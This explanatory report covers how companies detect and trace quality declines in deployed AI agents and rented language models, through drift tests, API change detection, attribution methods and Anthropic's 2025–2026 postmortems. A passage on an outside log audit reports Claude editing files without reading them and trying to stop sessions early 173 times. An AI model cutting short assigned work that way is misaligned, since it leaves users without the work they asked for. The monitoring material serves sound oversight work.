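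*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses no labels after release. They train a second model to predict the deployed model's errors, and use labelled data to choose a cutoff above which a case counts as likely to have a large error. A confidence sequence then tracks the share of such cases. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if cases with small errors land above the cutoff no more often than before release, which nobody can check without labels. The method also doesn't guarantee detection, and it would miss the support company's change of refund policy.

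The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts among thousands of artificial ones in four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison isn't quite even, because each method was scored against what it would have found with true labels. By that standard, 2,971 shifts counted as harmful for the first method and 1,218 for the second.

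Amoukou and colleagues ran a more realistic test on US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. Their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler method detected 1%. About 2% of their method's alarms were false, so an alarm is worth investigating. But because the method missed about half the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is still performing well.

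### Late labels and dependent tasks

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use labels that arrive late or in batches, but the wait adds to the detection delay. If the support company has to wait 30 days to learn whether a refund arrived, even the best test will raise an alarm at least 30 days late.

Labels that arrive at different speeds cause false alarms. Suppose customers complain about a failed refund within days, but the company counts a refund as successful only after 30 days without a complaint. The first results for any week will then all be failures, and 22 failures in a row can raise the betting score from 1 to 20. The company can prevent this by waiting until all the tasks from a given day are 30 days old, then adding that day's successes and failures to the score at the same time.

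Dependence between tasks is harder to handle. Timans and colleagues don't assume that results are independent, but they test the strict claim that the next task has at most a 20% chance of failure, whatever happened before. An agent that fails on 20% of tasks in the long run can violate this if its failures come in clusters.

Suppose each customer sends five similar tasks, which all succeed or all fail. The score is then multiplied by 1.15⁵ = 2.01 or by 0.9625⁵ = 0.83, and the average multiplier per customer is

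0.20 × 2.01 + 0.80 × 0.83 ≈ 1.06

The score now tends to grow when nothing has changed, and the lifetime false alarm probability rises from at most 5% to about 50%. The company can fix this by averaging each customer's results into one number between 0 and 1 and placing a single bet on it. If three of a customer's five tasks fail, the multiplier is 1 + 0.1875 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.075. Averaging by customer won't help with an outage that affects many customers at once, but the company would probably want an alarm for that anyway.

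### Stopping a single agent run

Developers can use the same mathematics to monitor one agent during a task. Many use a verifier, a model that scores the agent's work after each step. If they stop a run whenever the score looks low, the problem of repeated looks returns, because a long run gives the verifier many chances to raise a false alarm, which here means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

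E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, starts with a few hundred finished runs whose outcomes are known. After each step of a new run, it estimates

M = (how likely these verifier scores are in a failed run) / (how likely they are in a successful run)

If a pattern of scores occurs in 30% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones, M is the ratio of the two, 6. Ville's inequality would give the alarm threshold directly if such ratios were exact, but they are estimates. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set aside some successful runs, record the highest M each reached, and choose a threshold that few of them exceeded. For a false alarm limit of 5%, their formula requires at least 116 successful runs for this step.

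The tests covered six sets of mathematics problems and questions, with three agents. On one set of questions, with a 40% limit on the share of successful runs stopped, the method stopped 78% of the runs that would have failed and 31% of those that would have succeeded. Using the verifier's scores directly stopped 84% of the runs that would have failed, but also 60% of those that would have succeeded, well over the limit.

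On one set of mathematics problems, stopping runs reduced the agent's token use to 84% of the original but also lowered its accuracy from 57% to 49%. Few companies would accept that trade just to save tokens, although it could make sense if they restarted the stopped runs or passed them to a person.

The false alarm guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If the support agent's tasks become harder or a developer changes its tools, successful runs may start to look like failures and the method may stop too many of them. The company should therefore let a small random share of flagged runs finish, to measure how often the alarm is wrong.

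## Detecting unannounced changes in a hosted language model

A company that rents a language model can access it only through an API, the interface its software uses to send requests and receive replies. The provider controls the weights and the serving stack and can change either without telling customers. If the support company's success rate falls and nobody there has edited the agent, a change in the rented model is an obvious possible cause, but the company can investigate the model only by sending it text.

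### Why the same name can give different behaviour

Many providers offer fixed version names so that customers can expect consistent behaviour. But behaviour can change even if the weights stay the same, because the provider can move the model to other hardware, install new inference software or edit a hidden system prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

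Even the weights behind a model's name may change. A provider can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, or it can send requests to another model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. The company published the switch in a changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have noticed the change only from the replies.

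Replies also vary when nothing has changed. A language model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software picks one at random with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. A high temperature makes replies more varied, while at a temperature near zero the software almost always picks the token with the highest score. The scores themselves fluctuate too, because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are, and successive requests may go to different machines. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and found that the probabilities of the next token wobbled around a steady average. One different reply is therefore no evidence of a change, and a customer needs a two-sample test on many replies.

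### Rerunning a benchmark

The most familiar method is to ask the model the same questions again and compare the scores. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. The method works with any API but soon becomes expensive. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

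Chauvin and colleagues tried a cheaper version with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They averaged the absolute change in accuracy on each question, so gains on some questions couldn't cancel losses on others.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the wording of replies, so it doesn't require known correct answers. The customer collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a reference. If the developer has published the model's weights, the customer can run its own copy as the reference and test whether the provider is serving the model faithfully. For a closed model, the customer has to use the API's own earlier replies as the reference.

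The test statistic is MMD, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the average similarity is 0.20 between two reference replies, 0.20 between two API replies and 0.185 between one of each. Then

MMD² = 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.03

With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It had much less power against a version that stored its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. When a model had been fine-tuned for one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. In a harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected swaps between models from different families, but detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

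In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model on one company's servers, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. The flagged endpoints included all of Perplexity's and none of Together AI's. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, is a co-founder of Together AI. The code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to three services that resell access to well-known models. One service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both differed from OpenAI's own. According to the study, passing the test does not guarantee that a service provides the model faithfully, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

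### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with the one they picked. These carry much more information than the token alone. In log-probability tracking, the customer repeatedly sends a one-letter prompt, asks for a single token and averages the log-probability of each candidate i before and after a possible change. The statistic is

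S = average over candidates of |average log-probability of i before − average log-probability of i now|

The p-value comes from shuffling the requests between the two periods, as with MMD.

Chauvin and colleagues tested three detection methods on 58 altered versions of each of five small models. They measured AUC, the chance that an altered model produces a larger statistic than an unaltered one. With ten samples per prompt, log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, but all three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights.

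The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests that came through OpenRouter.

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Their alarm rule was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It required S to be 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0, which means the candidates' probabilities had changed by a typical factor of about 2.7, so smaller changes could easily have gone unnoticed. The suspected changes are also unconfirmed. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to questions about them, and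 Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Watching for broken ties

The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the first token of each reply. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score. At a temperature of zero, an ordinary prompt gives the same token every time, and a small change to the model rarely alters it. A border input sometimes gives one token and sometimes another, until a small change breaks the tie. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test falls to zero for an ordinary prompt. They also prove that, in the same limit, the ratio for an exact tie grows without bound for almost any kind of small change.

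The customer finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The customer then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. At each later check, the customer sends the five prompts three times each and computes each prompt's total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token shares.

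If a prompt used to give "yes" and "no" equally often and now always gives "yes", the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Three identical answers to one such prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give them a quarter of the time. But it would give three identical answers to each of the five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

Chauvin and colleagues tested 131 live endpoints and found at least one border input for 78% of them. The method fails when an API hides the model's reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral, which is valuable because public confirmation of such changes is rare.

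| Method | Access needed | Yearly cost | Smallest change detected | Live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | Removal of 1/16 of the weights | None reported |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | $146 | Removal of half the weights | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | One fine-tuning step | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints |
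| B3IT | First token | $2.20 | One fine-tuning step (AUC 0.87) | 8 changes on 53 endpoints |

The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. For the first three methods, they cover one request per prompt per hour, so a ten-sample comparison takes ten hours. For B3IT, they cover a full check of 15 requests every hour. The figure for Model Equality Testing also depends heavily on its settings. At a temperature of zero, the method reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. All the laboratory comparisons come from the researchers who invented the two cheapest methods. They tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, so sensitivity may differ for the largest commercial models.

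### What the 2023 ChatGPT dispute settled

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. It reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers and at producing code that ran. Many users took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The apparent collapse was largely a change in which answer the model guessed. The coding test was also flawed, because it marked correct code as a failure if the reply included any other text.

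Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite, so it was about as accurate as giving the same answer every time. But the March version was right about most of the primes and most of the composites, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

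The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise as composite.

Much of the fall also came from how GPT-4 responded to the instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, but the June version wrote about four. Without that instruction, the gap between the versions shrank from 33 percentage points to 9. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt) and behaviour (what it does with the prompt it gets).

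Chen and colleagues showed that customers who kept the same prompts when moving from one version to the next could get very different results. OpenAI had openly named both versions, so the study isn't evidence that it secretly changed a fixed one. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the original tests were not evidence of a loss of ability, but not that GPT-4 had kept its abilities on every other task. They also accepted that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost ability, since a product's prompts may stop working. Zou himself told Scientific American, for *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

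### Changed, replaced or worse?

A statistical test can show that the distribution of outputs has changed. A customer can show that the provider replaced the model only with the provider's confirmation or a close match to another known model, and can show that quality fell only if someone scores the answers.

A large change in outputs doesn't prove that the model was replaced. The distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and Meta's published weights was about 0.03, roughly the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Perplexity's replies also looked less varied than the reference replies, and different sampling settings could cause that difference even with the same weights. Log-probability tracking also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware.

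A change in outputs also doesn't prove that quality fell. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences on a coding benchmark. Together AI's customers may even have got better answers after the switch, because the new model was larger and more recent.

Quality can also fall without triggering these tests. If a provider shortens replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, the first token may stay the same while the answers lose useful detail.

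### How little a status notice may disclose

Providers publish notices about some problems, but these may not help a customer work out what happened. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* on its status page. GPT-6.1 Sol was then a recent OpenAI model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol has since followed it.

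The notice listed three affected API services and stated that OpenAI was investigating "a potential issue". Eight minutes after it appeared, the notice did not include a symptom, a cause or the share of requests affected. OpenAI used the same wording the next day for a problem with a different product, according to *Degraded Performace on ChatGPT Work* (2026), a page on the outage-tracking site Pingoru.

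It is unclear whether the model's answers got worse in October. The notice's title suggests they did, but OpenAI had also used the label "Degraded performance" in July for a notice about slow replies and timeouts, and no later explanation of the October problem is easy to find. OpenAI gave slightly more detail in an earlier notice, which IsDown's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reproduces. That notice said that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users" and, about eight hours later, that OpenAI had applied a mitigation.

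### A routine for customers

The support company could monitor its rented model as follows:

1. Use the cheapest test that the API allows. If it returns log-probabilities, send a one-letter prompt every hour and compare the latest 24 results with a reference. If it shows only the first token, check five border inputs three times each, once a day. If it hides the reasoning, collect ten replies to each of 25 typical support requests every week and use Model Equality Testing.
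2. Keep the version name, temperature, system prompt and length limit fixed. Collect the reference while the agent is working acceptably, and spread the requests over whole days, because server load affects the results.
3. Set the threshold to suit the number of tests. At the 5% level, an hourly test would produce about 438 false alarms a year and a daily test about 18. A daily test with a threshold of 0.27% would produce about one. It is safer still to check the threshold against a few weeks of results from the service itself and to require a second positive result before acting.
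4. After each alarm, measure quality. Run the 500-task test set three times through the complete agent and compare the average with the ten baseline runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is √(1/3 + 1/10), or about 0.66 points, so a 3-point fall would be clear. If an LLM judge scores the results, check first that the judge hasn't changed.
5. If quality has held up, record the date and collect a new reference. If it has fallen, send the provider the date, the test results and examples of worse answers.

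Even the weekly option is affordable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With 600 tokens in each request and 250 in each reply, the 250 requests would cost about $0.93 a run, plus any charge for hidden reasoning. The company should still run its test set daily, even when there is no alarm, because that can catch a drop in quality that doesn't change the first token.

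## Tracing a decline to its source

An alarm gives the support company the approximate size and date of a decline, but not its cause. Attribution means finding which change or mechanism was responsible. In the same week, requests may have become harder, an engineer may have broken a prompt or a data feed, and the model's provider may have changed something. The cause could also be an attack or emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody programmed or induced from outside).

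### The order of work

It makes sense to begin with checks that need only existing records and to leave new experiments until later:

1. Confirm the decline. Check that the judge, the instructions to human checkers and the sampling method have stayed the same, then score a fresh sample. Alarms tend to go off when chance has made results look worse than they are, so the fresh sample gives a fairer estimate of the size.
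2. Divide the results by type of request, customer group and version of the system.
3. Compare the start of the decline with the change log. The log should cover prompts, tools, help pages, routing and running experiments as well as models, with the time of each change and the share of traffic it affected.
4. Replay saved tasks on the old and new versions.
5. Remove one change at a time from the new version and measure again.

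The change log can only identify possible causes, because a company that releases something every day will always find a release just before a decline. The search also has to go back further than the alarm, to when the change began. With CUSUM, a common estimate of that point is the last task before the alarm at which the score was zero.

### Splitting the fall into parts

Suppose the support agent's mix of simple, medium and hard requests moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, and its success on medium requests falls from 80% to 74%. The overall rate is now

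0.40 × 90% + 0.30 × 74% + 0.30 × 55% = 74.7%

which is 5.3 points below the baseline of 80%. The company can split the fall into a part due to the mix and a part due to the success rates:

mix: sum of (old share − new share) × old rate = 0.10 × 90 − 0.10 × 55 = 3.5 points

rates: sum of new share × (old rate − new rate) = 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 points

So even completely fixing the medium requests would recover only about a third of the loss. The 1.8-point contribution is also uncertain. The weekly sample contains about 900 medium requests, so the 74% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for the contribution is about 0.9 to 2.7 points.

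The success rate within a type may fall because the medium requests became harder, even if the agent did not get worse. Comparing results by version can help. If half the traffic had a new prompt, and medium requests succeeded 80% of the time with the old prompt but 68% with the new one, the new prompt would be the likely cause. The comparison is weaker if the company gave the new prompt to particular customers rather than a random half.

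### Replaying tasks and removing changes

Replaying medium requests from both periods on both versions separates the two explanations:

| Requests | Agent worse: old version | Agent worse: new version | Requests harder: old version | Requests harder: new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline period | 80% | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| This week | 80% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

Giving both versions the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that out of 500 medium requests, the old version alone succeeds on 50 and the new version alone succeeds on 20. The new version's success rate is then 6 points lower, with a standard error of √(50 + 20 − 30²/500) / 500, or about 1.65 points. With two separate samples of 500, the standard error would be 2.65 points.

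Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a classifier. The replay must not issue real refunds, so the company has to use a test copy of its tools or recorded results. If the new version sends a query that the old one never sent, there is no recorded result to return. The company also can't restore an old version of a rented model once the provider has changed it.

If the replay implicates the new version, the last step is to remove its changes one by one (ablation). Changes can interact, so it helps to also add each one separately to the old version. Suppose one edit shortens the help-page extracts and another asks for brief answers. Success on medium requests is 80% with neither edit, 80% with only the first, 79% with only the second and 74% with both. Removing the first edit from the new version recovers 5 points and removing the second recovers 6, although the total loss is only 6.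 Adding either edit alone to the old version lowers success by at most 1 point, so that test by itself would make both look nearly harmless.

### Shapley attribution

The same problem arises when the mix and the success rates change together. Suppose that success on medium requests stays at 80%, but success on hard requests, which have become more common, falls from 55% to 49%. The overall rate is again 74.7%. If the company counts the change in mix first, the mix accounts for 3.5 points of the decline and the lower success rate for 1.8. If it counts the success rate first, the mix accounts for 4.1 points and the lower success rate for 1.2, because the extra hard requests are then counted at 49% success instead of 55%.

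Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a similar problem in game theory averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it assigns 3.8 points to the mix and 1.5 to the lower success rate, which add up to 5.3.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply this idea to shifts in data. They divide the joint distribution into parts, each the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. For any set of parts, they use importance weighting to estimate how the model would perform if only those parts had changed. Each part's attribution is its average effect on performance over all orders in which the parts could change. The number of sets doubles with every added part, from 32 for five parts to about a million for 20, so large problems need approximations.

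The method needs labelled data from both periods, and someone has to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. The records must include every variable in the graph. The parts must be able to change independently of one another, and every value in the new data must also occur in the old data.

Zhang and colleagues show why the graph is necessary with a model that predicts y as φx. In one case y causes x, and the average of y rises. In the other x causes y, and the average of x rises. If the average goes from μ₁ to μ₂, the mean squared error changes in both cases by

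(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

With φ = 0.5 and an average that rises from 0 to 2, the error increases by 1 in both cases. y accounts for the whole increase in the first case, and x does in the second. Observational data alone generally isn't enough to determine the direction of causation, so a wrong causal graph can produce a precise but wrong attribution.

Zhang and colleagues also keep the model fixed. A company that has changed its agent would have to treat the version as an extra factor and measure its effect by replay.

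### Changed customers or broken data

Input data can change because the population has changed or because the software that records the data has failed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

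How accurately a method estimates performance without labels can depend on whether behaviour has really changed or the data is faulty. Leest and colleagues tested two methods of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of departures it catches, on a scale from 0 to 1. When behaviour really changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average. When a simulated fault replaced half of the users' activity with zeros, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. Optimal transport, which carries known outcomes over from old records to new ones, was off by 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the change in behaviour.

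Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes:

1. Use the pipeline's records to find what broke, such as a field that is now missing in 60% of rows.
2. Introduce the same fault into the old data at the same rate, and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the old data to match the new population, using only columns that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the model and score it against the known outcomes.
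5. Repeat with one fault repaired. The difference is the estimated gain from that repair.

On 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the combined method's average error in estimating the F1 score was 2.6 points out of 100, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On the music data, its error was 6.8, compared with 9.9 and 11.2. The combined method usually did best, but on loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change gave the smallest F1 error. An error of 6.8 points would be too large to detect a 3-point fall.

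The estimates of how much each repair would help look more useful. Leest and colleagues simulated five faults over 12 weeks of the music data. In week 6, the software failed to attach many users' profiles. This would have looked alarming on a dashboard, but fixing it would have helped little. A changed payment table mattered most that week. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units was the most valuable repair, but without the adjustment for the new population, its estimated gain was slightly negative. The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

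All the faults were artificial, and in most of the tests the researchers assumed that someone had already identified them. The data were tabular, and the pipelines were fairly simple. The approach should also work for an agent's tools, though nobody has shown this yet. If the support company's order database started returning incomplete records for 10% of orders, the company could blank the same fields in 10% of its saved tasks and replay them.

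### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's two postmortems show how difficult attribution can be even for a company that controls the weights, the serving stack and the harness. Users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It found three overlapping bugs:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
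- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.
- A rewrite of the sampling code, which the postmortem dates to both 25 and 26 August, exposed a fault in a compiler. The software could then drop the likeliest next token. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

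In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. The following August, they fixed what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. This exposed the third bug, a separate error in a fast method of finding the most likely tokens. The error appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and could come or go when engineers turned on debugging tools. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway.

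About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A much smaller share of misrouted requests could produce that figure. If each message went to a randomly chosen server and 0.8% were misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But the routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict one another.

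Anthropic says the decline was hard to trace because Claude could recover from mistakes, the company relied on noisy evaluations, and it had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the load-balancing change made that day. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and has promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

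A small routing fault is hard to detect in an average. Suppose 0.8% of the support agent's tasks go to a bad server, where the success rate drops from 80% to 40%. Overall success falls by 0.3 percentage points, less than half the standard error of the weekly figure. But 24 of the 3,000 checked tasks would come from that server, and about 10 of those would succeed, compared with the 19 expected at the normal rate. That gap is nearly five standard errors, though the company can see it only if its log records which server handled each task.

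Stopping at the first cause that fits is also risky. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an incident notice in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to an inference software update it had already reversed. The dates match the second bug on the list, but the other two were separate problems.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Code users again complained for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to the harness and its settings. The model's weights and the API were unaffected.

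On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released an update to reduce the computation needed to resume old sessions. The update was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. Each deletion also made the system reprocess text it would normally have stored, which probably explains separate complaints that usage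 limits were running out too fast.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One concerned message queuing on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released the fix on 10 April. It later gave the faulty code to its review tool. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

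On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

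Anthropic doesn't report the margin of error on the 3%, how many evaluations it ran, or whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. If it ran 20, one could easily show a significant fall by chance. Chance is less likely because the result was the same with two models, and withdrawing one line has little downside, so the decision was reasonable even on modest evidence. Anthropic also found that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the line on its own might have missed the problem.

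### An outside audit of the same period

On 2 April 2026, before Anthropic had identified these causes, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of Claude Code logs on GitHub. According to VentureBeat (2026), it covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that Claude had become unreliable for complex engineering. A report with the same counts appears under the name benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude wrote it from the user's logs. It describes a shift from reading code to editing it straight away:

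| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The report attributes the decline to a reduction in Claude's reasoning, which it estimates had already reached about 67% by late February. It also says that the drop in quality coincided with an early March update that hid the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that the update changed only the display. Saved logs no longer contained the reasoning, so an analysis of them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a fair objection to the reasoning figures from after the update, but it doesn't affect the February figures or the counts of reads and edits.

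Neither side's explanation fits the timing well. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the display changed and before the first change in Anthropic's postmortem. Cherny mentions two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. A setting introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to think, fits the dates. The medium effort default, which he dates to 3 March, came too late to explain a fall in February.

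The user's work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. His API requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. benvanik acknowledges this but doesn't adjust the ratios for it, so some of the decline could come from a different mix of tasks. A script also detected Claude trying to stop early 173 times after 8 March and never before. The user wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero may only mean that these attempts weren't being counted yet.

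The logs in Laurenzo's audit end on 1 April, six days after the caching bug appeared and two weeks before the prompt change. They are evidence mainly about the effort setting, although InfoQ says the audit's symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes. A user could have tested the effort setting directly by repeating the same coding tasks at medium and high effort, with and without the February setting.

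Other outside comparisons were weaker. BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6's score on its BridgeBench benchmark had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six they shared, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that drop came from one result that nobody had repeated. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security firm that measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article gives too little detail to judge the method. It also cites a test in which 52% of Opus 4.7's coding tasks contained a vulnerability, up from 51% for Opus 4.1, but a one-point gap between two models is almost no evidence of whether either got worse over time.

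Anthropic wrote both postmortems, and no outside investigator has published a check of its servers or internal tests. The embarrassing technical detail makes the accounts more credible, but it doesn't show that their lists of causes are complete. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published a week before the second postmortem, the company acknowledged the effort change but denied that a shortage of computing power caused it. It later told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Lower effort uses fewer tokens, which Cherny cited as one benefit, so outsiders can't rule out cost as part of the motive.

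### Finding the agent and step at fault

When a system divides a task among several agents, even a single failure may need to be traced to the agent that caused it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. One system was a carefully designed team of five agents, and an algorithm generated the rest. The tasks were realistic questions that required tools such as a web browser.

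Three experts identified the responsible agent and step in each failure. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, partly because they had to revisit websites to see whether an agent had overlooked information or it wasn't there. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments and settled those by discussion.

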